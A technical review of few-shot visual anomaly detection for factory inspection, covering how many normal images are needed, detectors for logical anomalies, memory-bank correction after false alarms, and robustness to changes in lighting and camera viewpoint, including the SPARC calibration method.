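LoCoOp's gains appear mainly on images of scenery. The unknown objects at the recycling plant will be things like pipes and shoes, so the average over the four datasets is a poor guide to how many of them would be mistaken for bottles, cans or cartons.

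## Do a few images cover normal appearance?

With a good encoder, a detector can reach an AUROC of 97% on MVTec AD from a single image of each product. This suggests that thousands of patches from one image can replace hundreds of images. But if a defect-free bottle differs from the photographed ones in a way that changes its encoder features, the detector needs an image of that kind of bottle.

### How many images it takes to include a variant

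Suppose that 10% of good bottles come from a second mould that leaves a visible seam. If an engineer picks k good bottles at random, the probability that none of them has the seam is

$$P(\text{variant missing}) = (1-p)^k$$

where p is the variant's share of production. The table gives this probability for several values of p and k.

| Share of production | 1 image | 4 images | 8 images | 16 images | Images needed to bring it below 5% |
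|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.4% | below 0.1% | 5 |
| 10% | 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 299 |

For uncommon variants, the number in the last column is roughly 3/p. The formula does not depend on the number of patches, so increasing the resolution or adding rotated copies of the same four bottles does not change the 66%.

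How the engineer picks the bottles can matter more than how many they pick. Four bottles taken one after another may all come from one mould, which makes the real probability higher than 66%. An engineer who knows the factory uses two moulds can cover both with two images by photographing one bottle from each.

A normal variant missing from the training images may hardly affect a benchmark score. If seamed bottles make up 10% of normal bottles and an otherwise perfect detector ranks them all as more anomalous than every defective bottle, AUROC falls from 100% to 90%. If they make up only 1%, it falls to 99%. But on a line where one bottle in a thousand is defective, flagging that 1% produces about ten false alarms for each defect.

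### Flownomaly

*Flownomaly* (Ribeiro, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) tests a new few-shot detector with different numbers of images, including full training sets. The detector estimates a normal counterpart for each test patch and measures the distance between the two.

1. Pass the normal images and 30 rotated copies of each through a frozen DINOv2 encoder.
2. Mix each patch feature x with Gaussian noise ε, using a random t between 0 and 1:

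$$z_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\varepsilon$$

3. Train a small network v to predict x − ε from z_t and t.
4. Mix each test feature x with noise at a fixed t, recover its counterpart in one step and score the difference:

$$\hat{x} = z_t + (1-t)\,v(z_t,t), \qquad a(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$$

The recovery step follows from step 2, because x = z_t + (1 − t)(x − ε). The network receives only z_t, so its best prediction of x − ε is an average over the normal features that could have produced z_t, and the recovered x̂ is an average of those features. For example, suppose one component is always −2 or 2 in normal patches, t is 0.65 and the noise is zero. A test value of 2 is recovered as 2 and scores 0, while a value of 5 is also recovered as about 2 and scores 9.

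When t is near 0, the mixture is almost pure noise and every patch comes back as the overall mean, while near 1 every patch comes back unchanged. Ribeiro and colleagues choose t without any defective images, by comparing the score's sensitivity to small changes in a feature with the highest scores of normal patches. On most products, the resulting AUROC was less than 0.2 points below that of the best t in hindsight, but on VisA's second macaroni set it was 4.8 points below.

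With one normal image, the patches used to fit the network, decide when to stop training and choose t all come from rotated views of that image. Checks on these patches can detect a network that fails on a new angle, but they cannot detect one that fails on another good bottle because it has a seam the photographed bottle lacks.

### What more images add

Flownomaly shows that patches from a single image can replace additional images for some textures. With one image, it reached an AUROC of 100% on MVTec AD's carpet, grid, leather and tile. PatchCore had failed on the grid with one image because the grid's orientation varies, and Flownomaly probably did better because it used rotated copies of its image.

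Across all products, more images still helped considerably. The table shows the number of wrongly ordered pairs per 1,000 pairs of one good and one defective product.

| Dataset | 1 image | 2 images | 4 images | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 22 | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| VisA | 47 | 39 | 37 | 11 |

Using the full set instead of four images removed 80% of the errors on MVTec AD and 70% on VisA. The full-set runs used the same encoder and no rotated copies, so the improvement came from more products. This is good evidence that four images leave out normal variation that matters, even for a detector with strong features.

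Ribeiro and colleagues also compared five detectors on Real-IAD, which covers 30 products and has images of each specimen from five fixed angles. Each "sample" in the table is one specimen, so four samples are 20 images. The figures are image AUROC in per cent, averaged over three random choices of samples.

| Normal samples | Images | PatchCore | PromptAD | AnomalyDINO | SubspaceAD | Flownomaly |
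|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 79.5 | 79.4 | 82.5 | 85.2 | 88.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 81.6 | 80.6 | 84.2 | 86.3 | 88.7 |
| 4 | 20 | 83.3 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 89.5 |

Flownomaly did better with one sample than SubspaceAD did with four. Both usually use the largest DINOv2 encoder on a grid of the same size, so a better model of normal features probably helped more than three extra samples.

This does not show that one specimen covers normal appearance. Even with four Real-IAD samples, Flownomaly put 105 of 1,000 pairs in the wrong order, nearly three times as many as with four VisA images. The small gain from extra samples also matches what the coverage formula predicts for uncommon variants. Going from one specimen to four lowers the chance of missing a variant found in 10% of specimens only from 90% to 66%. The five camera angles show more sides of each specimen, but there are still only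 one, two or four independent specimens. This comparison has no full-set results for Real-IAD, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors more specimens would remove.

### How much the choice of images matters

If a few images miss part of normal appearance, results should depend on which images the engineer picks. Dataset averages hide this variation because good and bad luck on different products largely cancel out. With one sample, Flownomaly's average over the 30 products in Real-IAD varied by only 0.2 points (one standard deviation) between choices of sample. Results for a factory setting up one product could vary more.

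The table shows Flownomaly's results for three products that are sensitive to the choice. Each entry is the mean and standard deviation of image AUROC, in per cent, over three choices.

| Product | 1 image or sample | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule (MVTec AD) | 88.1 ± 13.7 | 92.9 ± 5.5 | 91.9 ± 6.3 |
| Second macaroni set (VisA) | 84.1 ± 7.6 | 87.7 ± 2.3 | 88.4 ± 3.7 |
| Audio jack (Real-IAD) | 79.2 ± 6.7 | 79.3 ± 9.8 | – |

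AUROC cannot exceed 100%, so the capsule figures imply that the worst of the three single images gave about 73%. An engineer who picked that image would have a poor detector and, without defective capsules to test it on, might not notice. The choice of image made almost no difference for carpet, leather or tile.

SubspaceAD's results also varied widely on the capsule and on the same macaroni set. Two different models thus gave variable results on the same products, which suggests that the cause is variation among good specimens. Three choices are too few to measure the spread well, though, and the increase for the audio jack from one sample to two may be due to chance.

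### When every patch is normal

The swapped wires in MVTec AD's cables are a logical anomaly, which a patch bank misses however many images it contains. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* describes logical anomalies as violations of rules on the presence, number, position or combination of parts. The standard benchmark for them is MVTec LOCO, which has 3,644 images of five products: breakfast boxes, juice bottles, pushpins, bags of screws and splicing connectors. It also contains structural anomalies, such as scratches and dents.

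Suppose a good bag holds two bolts and two nuts, and a defective bag holds one bolt and three nuts. Every nut patch matches a stored one, so the defective bag gets a low anomaly score. Flownomaly also scores each patch separately, and it gave empty anomaly maps for a cable with swapped wires and a circuit board with a missing component.

A feature that summarises the whole image can reveal a wrong count of parts. If every bolt patch has the feature (1, 0), every nut patch has (0, 1), and all parts are the same size, the mean feature is (0.5, 0.5) for the good bag and (0.25, 0.75) for the bad one. The mean would not change if two parts swapped places, unless the encoder's features also reflect position.

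*UniSLAD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines such summaries with patch banks. It pools each image's patch features in two ways and joins the results into one vector. One way gives extra weight to high values, and the other discards the most extreme values before averaging. The method then estimates the mean and covariance of these vectors over the normal images, and scores a test image by the Mahalanobis distance of its vector from that mean. The table shows image AUROC in per cent on MVTec LOCO with the full set of normal images.

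| Detector | Logical anomalies | Structural anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 74.0 | 89.3 |
| Patch bank alone | 73.4 | 90.3 |
| Whole-image features alone | 91.1 | 86.2 |
| Both | 84.7 | 91.9 |
| Complete UniSLAD | 91.6 | 94.4 |

Whole-image features raised AUROC on logical anomalies by almost 18 points over the patch bank. Adding the patch bank to these features improved detection of structural anomalies but lowered AUROC on logical ones by over 6 points. The complete method avoids this trade-off by also adding a second encoder and a covariance-aware distance for patches.

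These results do not carry over to the few-shot setting. Pooling turns all the patches of an image into a single example, so patches cannot substitute for additional images. Four normal images give only four vectors from which to estimate a mean and a covariance.

Whole-image features also often miss fine distinctions. On the bags of screws, UniSLAD reached only 78.5% on logical anomalies, because washers resemble nuts and some defects are small differences in screw length. Methods that divide the image into parts scored 95.2% to 99.9%, but needed extra annotations. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) adds object counts without annotated parts and reports 89.0% on MVTec LOCO's logical anomalies and 95.9% on its structural ones.

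### Matching objects one to one

*ObjectCore* (Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj, 2026) addresses logical anomalies using one to four normal images. Its detector compares whole objects as well as patches.

1. Find objects in the normal images with a detector that accepts text prompts, using the prompt "part". Then fine-tune the detector on its own findings, so that it finds more of the objects.
2. Outline each object with a segmentation model and average the patch features inside the outline to get one vector o.
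3. Store all patch features in an ordinary memory bank, and store the list of objects for each normal image separately.
4. For a test image, retrieve the most similar normal image and pair the objects of the two images so that the total cost is as low as possible. With m for the size of an object's outline, the cost of a pair is

$$d(o_t,o_s) = 1-\cos(o_t,o_s) + 0.1\,|m_t-m_s|$$

5. Give each unpaired object a high anomaly score and each paired object the cost of its pair, then add the scores from the patch bank.

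The pairing is one to one, so each nut in the normal image can pair with only one nut in the test image. In the bag with one bolt and three nuts, the third nut has to pair with a bolt in the normal image, which is a poor match.

On MVTec LOCO, ObjectCore reached an AUROC of 72.5% with one image, 74.6% with two and 80.8% with four, over both kinds of anomaly. Its lead over PromptAD grew from 1.3 points with one image to 7.3 with four. Its four-image result is close to the 81.7% that PatchCore reaches with the full set, though far below UniSLAD's 93.1%. Finding the objects is part of the difficulty, since AUROC rose to 83.6% when Fučka and colleagues labelled the objects in the four images by hand.

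A detector that describes whole objects still needs normal images of every variant. MVTec LOCO's juice bottles contain cherry, banana or lemon juice, and the supplement to *ObjectCore* (2026) states that the detector flags any flavour missing from the normal images. If the three flavours are equally common, four random bottles have only a 44% chance of including all of them. Choosing the four images to show every normal variant raised AUROC by 1.6 points.

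### Correcting the memory bank after false alarms

An engineer who doesn't know all the variants in advance can add them as they appear. A missing variant that makes up 10% of production turns up after ten bottles on average. If it sets off a false alarm, the engineer can inspect the bottle and add its patches to the bank.

In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari tested this idea with a version of PatchCore. When a reviewer marks a flagged image as normal, the system adds those of its patches p that differ enough from the existing bank M:

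$$\min_{m\in M}\lVert p-m\rVert > \tau$$

τ is the median distance between normal patches in the review images and the original bank. If the reviewer finds a missed defect, the system removes the five stored patches nearest to the most unusual patch in the defective image.

The evaluation used 70% of MVTec AD's test images for review and measured AUROC on the other 30%. Without this split, the results would be misleading, because a corrected image matches its own patches in the bank. On several products, an earlier version without the threshold τ got better on the reviewed images but worse on the held-out ones.

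The table shows some of the results with a bank built from ten normal images. The figures are averages over 20 random splits, with AUROC in per cent.

| Product | Before correction | After correction | Full training set, no correction | Images reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 73.2 | 90.4 | 82.6 | 12 |
| Metal nut | 67.7 | 92.7 | 90.0 | 42 |
| Zipper | 75.0 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 44 |
| Capsule | 56.0 | 69.9 | 94.0 | 80 |
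| Screw | 46.7 | 67.1 | 87.0 | 90 |
| Average of all 15 products | 77.8 | 88.3 | 93.7 | 38 |

Correction significantly improved results for 12 of the 15 products and harmed none. According to the paper's summary, ten samples with corrections outperform hundreds without them, but this clearly holds only for the toothbrush and the metal nut. On average, the corrected banks scored 5.4 points lower than the full training sets.

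The starting banks were also unusually weak. They kept only 1% of the patches from ten images, or 78 patches. Their average AUROC was 77.8%, lower than the 83.4% that PatchCore reached with one image in the WinCLIP developers' test. A single correction can add hundreds of patches, so some of the improvement may come from undoing this compression rather than from covering new variants.

With banks built from the full training sets, correction significantly helped only four products: the toothbrush by 10.1 points, the metal nut by 8.9, the zipper by 5.1 and the screw by 4.8. Abbas and colleagues conclude that correction helps where the bank undersamples normal appearance. The number of new patches that passed the threshold partly supports this. Each correction added 271 of 784 patches for the metal nut and 236 for the zipper, but only 65 for tile and 78 for the transistor, neither of which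 improved significantly. However, each correction also added 230 patches for the grid, yet its AUROC fell by 3.1 points. Bank size is a poorer guide to which products benefit, since the toothbrush had the smallest bank but the screw had one of the largest.

In a further test on the toothbrush, without the threshold τ, reviewing an average of 12.6 misclassified images raised AUROC to 97.2%, while labelling the same number of randomly chosen images raised it to only 90.1%. Adding every normal review image gave 97.4%, but finding them meant labelling about 29 images. Correcting false alarms produced the whole improvement, and removing patches after missed defects did not help. Corrections therefore work by adding normal images that the bank lacked, which the engineer can identify from the false alarms.

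A real engineer would do more work than the simulation suggests. The simulated reviewer saw only images the detector had misclassified, whereas an engineer would also have to inspect correct alarms, though these would be few on a line where defects are rare. Setting τ also required the review images known to be normal, which a new production line would not have at the start.

Corrections cannot help detect logical anomalies, because the bank already contains their patches. The reviewer can also make mistakes, which the simulation did not test because it took every verdict from the dataset's labels. One defective product marked as normal can add up to 784 patches to the bank. That is about 6% of a bank near the experiment's limit of 12,000 patches, but ten times the size of the 78-patch bank that a new line would start with.

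## Does normal appearance stay the same after deployment?

Deployment stationarity is the assumption that the appearance of normal images doesn't change after deployment. A new lamp would violate this assumption by changing how every bottle looks, and a detector that treats the new lighting as abnormal could flag the whole production. A mould that the engineer overlooked at set-up affects only some of the bottles. Four photographs from one session cannot test for stationarity because they were all taken under the same lamp and from the same camera position.

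Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, argue that detectors trained only on normal examples are particularly vulnerable to these shifts. Such a detector can learn to treat any feature the examples happen to share as a sign of normality. In their example, a bank's customers mostly make payments during business hours. A detector trained on those payments might flag honest payments made at night and miss a fraudulent one made at noon.

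### Aero-engine blades

*Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced AeBAD, which it describes as the first inspection dataset built around changes in normal appearance. Mechanics photograph the blades of an aircraft engine through a borehole, and the light and viewpoint depend on where the hole is. The main part, AeBAD-S, has 521 training images of good blades at different scales and positions, on black, grey or blue backgrounds. One test set keeps these conditions. Three others change the background, the lighting or the camera position, with the new positions mirroring those used in training.

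The table gives image AUROC in per cent. Reverse Distillation trains a second network to reproduce a pretrained encoder's features on normal images, and flags places where the two networks' features differ. MMR (masked multi-scale reconstruction) is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

| Detector | Same conditions | New background | New lighting | New viewpoint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
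| PatchCore | 75.2 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 60.1 | 71.0 |
| Reverse Distillation | 82.4 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| MMR | 85.6 | 84.4 | 88.8 | 79.9 | 84.7 |

PatchCore scores about 99% on MVTec AD but averages 71.0% on AeBAD-S. Changing conditions explain little of this gap, because PatchCore scores only 75.2% on AeBAD-S even when the conditions stay the same. About 24 of the 28 points come from the blades themselves, which are not aligned and have defects as small as a groove on the edge.

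The comparison within AeBAD-S suggests that a change in viewpoint is the main problem. PatchCore's score fell by 15 points with a new viewpoint, but by about one point or less with a new background or new lighting. This comparison is also imperfect, because each test set contains different images. Two detectors scored about 3 points higher under the new lighting than under the old, which suggests that the blades in the new-lighting set were slightly easier to judge.

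MMR lost only 5.7 points when the viewpoint changed. During training it hides 40% of each image's patches and learns to predict a pretrained encoder's features for the whole image from the patches that remain. Zhang and colleagues argue that the relation between the parts of a blade changes less than the parts' appearance. For example, the root of a blade gives a good idea of where the rest must be. This explanation is plausible, but MMR had hundreds of images from which to learn the relation.

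### Unfamiliar lighting in MVTec AD 2

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor to the standard benchmark that includes changes in lighting. The dataset has more than 8,000 images in eight inspection scenarios, each with at least four lighting conditions. *SuperAD* (2025), which describes a detector built for this dataset, lists the conditions as regular, underexposed, overexposed and with additional light sources. The training images show only defect-free products, and MVTec states that the test images include lighting that the training images may lack. The labels for part of the test set are secret, so researchers must submit their results to a server.

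State-of-the-art methods averaged below 60% AU-PRO on MVTec AD 2. As with AeBAD, this figure does not isolate the effect of lighting, because Heckler-Kram and colleagues also included transparent and overlapping objects, products that vary widely and extremely small defects. The measure may also be stricter, because results on this dataset often use a false-positive limit of 5% instead of 30%.

A better test compares the two secret test sets, one with standard lighting and one with mixed lighting. *SuperAD* reports that the detector MSFlow lost 51.1% in AU-PRO between them. MSFlow lost about half its score if that figure is relative, or almost all of it if the figure is in percentage points, since average scores started below 60%. Either way, lighting can reduce performance much more than it did on AeBAD-S.

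### Darker and smaller copies of the same images

Altering existing test images isolates the effect of a change completely, because the products and defects stay the same. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel did this with MVTec LOCO, using only its good products and its logical anomalies. They gave each test image one of seven conditions at random:

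- no change;
- brightness reduced by 20%, 40% or 60%;
- the picture shrunk by 5%, 10% or 15%, as if the camera had zoomed out, with the edge pixels repeated to fill the border.

They avoided brightening and zooming in, because overexposure or a tighter crop can remove a part from the image. They repeated the random assignment 100 times and averaged the results.

The four detectors that compare a test image with normal images (PatchCore, CSAD, SALAD and LogSAD) lost between 9.7 and 34.1 points of AUROC. CSAD divides the product into components and compares their patches with those of normal products. SALAD adds a check on how the components are arranged, and LogSAD combines a memory bank with matching rules written with the help of a language model. CSAD and SALAD, which did best on unaltered images, lost the most.

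PatchCore's AUROC fell by the fewest points, from 75.4% to 65.7%, but it also started lowest. PatchCore lost 38% of its margin above the 50% expected by chance, compared with 39% for LogSAD, 62% for CSAD and 74% for SALAD.

### Lost discrimination and moving scores

A detector can fail in two ways when conditions change, and a single AUROC for the mixed test set does not distinguish them. Suppose a detector scores two good and two defective bottles under the old lamp, and four more under a new one. The table shows two possible outcomes.

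| | Good, old lamp | Defective, old lamp | Good, new lamp | Defective, new lamp | AUROC, new lamp only | AUROC, both lamps mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost discrimination | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 3, 8 | 4, 7 | 50% | 75% |
| Moving scores | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 7, 8 | 11, 12 | 100% | 75% |

In the first case, the detector no longer separates good bottles from defective ones under the new lamp, so no threshold will help. In the second, every defective bottle still scores higher than every good one under each lamp, but the new lamp adds 6 to every score. A threshold of 4 now rejects every good bottle. Raising it to 9 fixes this under the new lamp, but would let the defective bottles through if the old lamp came back.

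Efe and Temizel measure the first failure as the drop from the AUROC on unaltered images to the average AUROC of the six altered conditions, each scored separately. They measure the second as the further drop when all seven conditions are mixed. The second drop can understate how far the scores move, because the mixture includes some unaltered images, which are easier. The table gives their results in per cent and the drops in percentage points.

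| Detector | Unaltered | Altered, scored separately | Mixed | Lost discrimination | Moving scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 75.0 | 68.1 | 22.7 | 6.9 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 85.6 | 62.3 | 10.8 | 23.3 |
| LogSAD | 89.2 | 77.5 | 73.9 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| PatchCore | 75.4 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 7.1 | 2.6 |

SALAD's scores mostly shifted, so setting a separate threshold for each condition would recover much of the performance it lost. This would help CSAD little. CSAD needs either a camera and lamp that stay as they were at set-up or some correction of the features themselves. Separate thresholds also require someone to notice that conditions have changed and find normal images for setting the new threshold.

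AeBAD's AUROC figures measure how well a detector ranks images within each test set, so they don't show whether scores shift between sets. PatchCore's AUROC stayed steady under new lighting, but a threshold set before the change might no longer work. Zhang and colleagues observed that every detector gave higher anomaly scores to the normal parts of blades once conditions changed.

Zooming out reduced accuracy much more than darkening did. Darkening the images by 60% lowered PatchCore's AUROC by only 2.7 points, but shrinking them by 15% lowered it by 18.1, to 57.3%. This agrees with the results on blades, where PatchCore worked under new lighting but not from a new viewpoint. CSAD lost as much from a 5% zoom-out as from a 60% loss of brightness. Part of the zoom effect may be artificial, because the borders of the shrunken images were filled with repeated pixels, which would not happen if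 a real camera moved back.

SALAD was the exception, losing more from darkening than from zooming out. The test also favoured SALAD. The network that maps a product's components was not public, so Efe and Temizel used maps that SALAD's developers had made from the unaltered images. SALAD might lose more if it had to make the maps from the altered images.

### A classifier trained on edited images

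If comparison with normal images causes the problem, a detector could avoid it by learning how faulty products differ from good ones under the same conditions. This requires images of faulty products, so Efe and Temizel create them from the normal images.

1. A person describes the product. One of the products is a box of pushpins, with exactly one pin in each of its 15 compartments.
2. A language model proposes 20 ways to break the description, such as "One compartment contains two pushpins", and writes an editing instruction for each.
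3. An image-editing model applies one instruction to each normal image. People review the results with the help of another model and discard edits that do not produce a valid anomaly.
4. A clustering step looks for distinct groups of normal images. It separates the juice bottles by flavour, for example, so that the classifier can learn which label belongs with which juice.
5. A pretrained network learns to assign each image to one of the normal groups or one of the anomaly types.

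With G for the set of normal groups and p_k(x) for the probability that image x belongs to class k, the anomaly score is the probability left over for the anomaly types:

$$s(x) = 1-\sum_{k \in G} p_k(x)$$

The edited image mostly keeps the lighting and camera position of the original, so neither helps the classifier tell the two images apart. A darker bottle should therefore provide less evidence for both "normal" and "anomalous", whereas its distance from a stored normal image may grow.

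The classifier reached 94.9% on unaltered images and 94.1% on the mixed test. That version's training included random changes of brightness and zoom, which gave it an unfair advantage. A second version trained without them scored 93.2% and 92.5%, with less than half a point lost to each kind of failure. This is strong evidence that a detector can stay accurate under these two changes without being trained on them.

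This result is weaker evidence about why the difference occurs. The classifier also trained on blurred, noisy, flipped and rotated images, and Efe and Temizel accept that some of this may have contributed to the result. CSAD and SALAD train on synthetic anomalies too, but they still compare the test image with normal data. To test that difference fairly, all the detectors would need the same encoder and training images.

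On unaltered images, the better version of the classifier scored 1.5 points below SALAD and 2.8 below CSAD, so a factory that can keep its lamp and camera fixed may prefer one of those methods. Someone must also write the description and check the edits. The classifier may miss faults that nobody listed, and the tests did not measure performance on them separately. The study did not cover scratches or dents, and Efe and Temizel make no claim about real lighting changes, which can also add noise and uneven shadows.

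For an engineer with four photographs, the largest obstacle is the size of the training set. Each product had 335 to 372 normal training images and 258 to 329 edited ones that passed the review. An editing model could make many faulty versions of four bottles, but the classifier would still see only four good bottles and might learn to recognise just those.

### Camera traps and hospital slides

Evidence from outside factories shows that the problem isn't limited to inspection and that large training sets don't remove it. *Env-Aware Anomaly Detection* (Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) uses iWildCam, a collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The paper divides an image into content, here the kind of animal, and style, such as the light, background and vegetation. A detector should flag an animal of an unknown class but accept a familiar one in front of unfamiliar trees.

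Eight simple detectors using features from an encoder trained on the known animals had an average AUROC of 63.0% on images whose style had changed. The average was 61.2% with features from a network pretrained on another dataset and 60.2% with features from a network with random weights. Pretrained features were therefore of little use with these detectors, although the networks were small and older than DINOv2.

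The training images came from several environments, so Smeu and colleagues then paired each image with the most similar one from a different environment and trained the encoder to give the two similar features. This raised average AUROC to 71.7%, 8.7 points above ordinary training. But training on pairs of altered copies of the same image, with no information about environments, reached 70.4%, so knowing the environments added only 1.3 points.

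Carvalho and colleagues tested six detectors on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. The training data consisted of about 150,000 images from three hospitals, and the detectors trained only on healthy tissue. Their average AUROC was about 73% at those hospitals and 67% at two new ones. One detector, Reverse Distillation, fell from about 83% to 71%, while another, MeanShift, fell by less than a percentage point.

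Some of this fall may come from harder slides, just as harder examples caused some of the fall with the blades. All six detectors scored 6 to 9 points lower at one of the familiar hospitals than at another, a gap as large as the average fall at the new hospitals.

Their remedy adds a penalty during training that makes healthy tissue look alike to the encoder, whichever hospital it comes from. With Z for an image's features and e and e′ for two hospitals, the penalty is

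$$\Omega = \sum_{e \neq e'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(Z \mid \text{normal}, e),\ P(Z \mid \text{normal}, e')\big)$$

where MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. The penalty raised the average at the new hospitals to about 70%, recovering roughly half of the loss.

A penalty that is too strong removes information the detector needs. Carvalho and colleagues illustrate this with points (x₁, x₂, x₃), where x₁ = x₂ for every normal point and x₃ records the environment. If an encoder keeps all three numbers, its output changes with the environment. If it keeps only x₁, the environment has no effect, but the normal point (1, 1, 1) and the anomaly (1, 2, 1) get the same feature. The right encoder keeps x₁ and x₂ and discards x₃.

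Finding that encoder requires examples from at least two environments, each labeled by environment. An engineer who photographs two bottles under each of two lamps would meet this requirement in principle, though two images per lamp are very few for estimating a distribution. Photographing all four bottles under one lamp would not show which features change with the lighting.

### Should the system ignore a new lamp?

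All these methods treat a change of lighting or viewpoint as harmless. Other research on OOD detection aims to detect such covariate shifts, because even a subtle one can make a model's predictions less reliable. Some of its tests mix ordinary ImageNet photographs with corrupted copies and count flagging a corrupted copy as correct. A detector that flagged every darkened image would do well on such a test but fail Efe and Temizel's test.

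Both positions can be right, because the same change may call for opposite responses in a factory and a hospital. The system cannot determine which response applies just by using better features.

In *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) want users of shift detectors to state which changes they permit. A shift detector compares a batch of recent images with a reference set instead of judging one image at a time. It might monitor a system that recognises animals by day and by night. A batch of night images always differs from a reference set that also contains daytime images, so a detector that only tests whether the two distributions are equal raises an alarm every night, and these alarms hide any unexpected change.

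In one framework, the user supplies a context variable c, such as the time of day, and the detector raises an alarm only for differences that c cannot explain. It computes a summary s of each image and tests whether P(s | c), rather than P(s), has changed.

Suppose good bottles have an average anomaly score of 1 by day and 3 by night, and 80% of the reference images are daytime images. The average for the reference set is then 1.4, so an ordinary night batch with an average of 3 looks suspicious. That batch looks normal when compared with only the night reference images, while a night batch with an average of 5 still stands out.

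A system that works on batches could also call a technician when the scores of all bottles suddenly rise, instead of rejecting the bottles. Such a rise is more likely to come from the lamp than from a hundred separate defects. But a worn mould that damages every bottle would cause the same rise, so someone would have to look at the bottles to find the cause.

Declaring a change acceptable does not give the detector examples of good products after the change. The night comparison works because the reference set contains night images. If an engineer declares a new lamp acceptable in advance, but all four photographs were taken under the old one, the detector still has no example of a good bottle under the new light.

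## Can a few images from the deployed camera correct the shift?

An engineer can fill this gap by photographing a few good bottles under the new lamp. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses two to eight such calibration images to correct patch features before a detector scores them. The correction needs no training and leaves the encoder and the detector's scoring rule unchanged. Two other methods from 2026 try to remove the effect of changed conditions without any images from the deployed camera. The difficulty for all three is removing that effect without also removing the evidence of defects.

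### SPARC

SPARC treats any difference between good products as harmless, so if the calibration images differ at some position, the detector should ignore that kind of difference there.

1. Pass k verified normal images from the new conditions through the encoder. At each cell of the patch grid, collect the k features and compute their mean μ̄.
2. Subtract the mean from each feature and find the directions that the deviations span. Store these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, as the columns of a matrix V.
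3. At the same cell of a test image, remove the part of the feature's deviation that lies along those directions:

$$f_{\text{corr}} = f - VV^{\top}(f-\bar\mu)$$

4. Correct the stored training features in the same way and rebuild the detector's reference from them.

For example, suppose two calibration images have the features (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) at some cell. Their mean is (1, 0, 0), and they differ only along the second axis, so V contains the single direction (0, 1, 0). A test feature (1, 3, 0.5) deviates from the mean by (0, 3, 0.5). SPARC removes the 3 and keeps the 0.5, which gives (1, 0, 0.5). But if a defect produces the feature (1, 3, 0), SPARC changes it to the mean, (1, 0, 0), and so erases the defect, even though its feature was three times as far from the mean as either calibration feature.

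As with PaDiM's covariance matrix, the k deviations span at most k − 1 directions. SPARC removes all of them by setting r = k − 1, so r needs no tuning. Han and colleagues could have removed only the strongest few, but they would have needed defective images to test how many to remove.

SPARC uses separate directions for each cell, so, like PaDiM, it needs each cell to show the same part of the scene in every image. If the bottles are misaligned, a cell may show glass in one image and belt in another, and SPARC could treat that difference as harmless.

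### A change that affects every image equally

The correction does not remove everything a new lamp does. For a test feature f and a training feature g at the same cell, the mean cancels out:

$$f_{\text{corr}} - g_{\text{corr}} = (I - VV^{\top})(f-g)$$

Suppose the new lamp adds 2 to the third component of every bottle's features. The calibration features become (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 2), which still differ only along the second axis. Every good bottle therefore stays 2 away from the training features. Han and colleagues acknowledge that SPARC does not remove such a shared offset.

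SPARC can remove the lamp's effect only along directions in which the calibration images differ from one another. It therefore suits MVTec AD 2, which has a mix of lighting conditions, better than a bottle line with one steady new lamp, where four calibration images would differ mainly because of the bottles themselves.

### Results with and without a shift

Han and colleagues tested nine detector configurations on four datasets. MVTec AD 2 and AeBAD-S (the aero-engine blades) include deliberate changes of conditions, but VisA and RAD (bolts, ribbons, sponges and tape) do not. Two of the configurations use AnomalyCLIP, a detector that scores an image from the encoder's summary vector, so correcting patch features cannot change its image score. The table shows results for the other seven configurations with eight calibration images. The first column gives image AUROC in per cent, and the others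 give changes in percentage points.

| Detector | MVTec AD 2, uncorrected | Change, MVTec AD 2 | Change, AeBAD-S | Change, VisA | Change, RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 68.7 | +14.8 | +2.2 | −0.3 | +4.0 |
| PaDiM | 59.9 | +21.7 | +1.0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| SPADE | 53.8 | +17.2 | +5.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 |
| AnomalyDINO | 71.7 | +10.3 | +1.8 | −1.6 | −0.2 |
| SubspaceAD | 70.9 | +14.9 | +14.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
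| WinCLIP | 62.9 | +16.4 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +3.0 |
| MuSc | 51.4 | +33.1 | +8.2 | −1.4 | −3.2 |

Across the two datasets with a shift, image AUROC rose by an average of 13.8 points and AU-PRO at the 30% limit by 3.5 points. The average gives equal weight to each of the eight products in MVTec AD 2 and the four test conditions in AeBAD-S, so MVTec AD 2 counts twice as much. The mean gain in image AUROC was 18.3 points on MVTec AD 2 and 4.8 points on AeBAD-S.

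Four of the seven detectors gained 2.2 points or less on AeBAD-S. MuSc gained more but reached 39.0%, still worse than chance. The gains were probably small partly because the blades appear at different positions and scales, so the same cell shows different parts in different images. This does not explain why SubspaceAD gained 14.5 points on the same images.

Without a deliberate shift, the changes were mostly small, some positive and some negative. The encoder can matter, though. With CLIP features, SPARC lowered PatchCore's AUROC on RAD from 90.5% to 74.2%.

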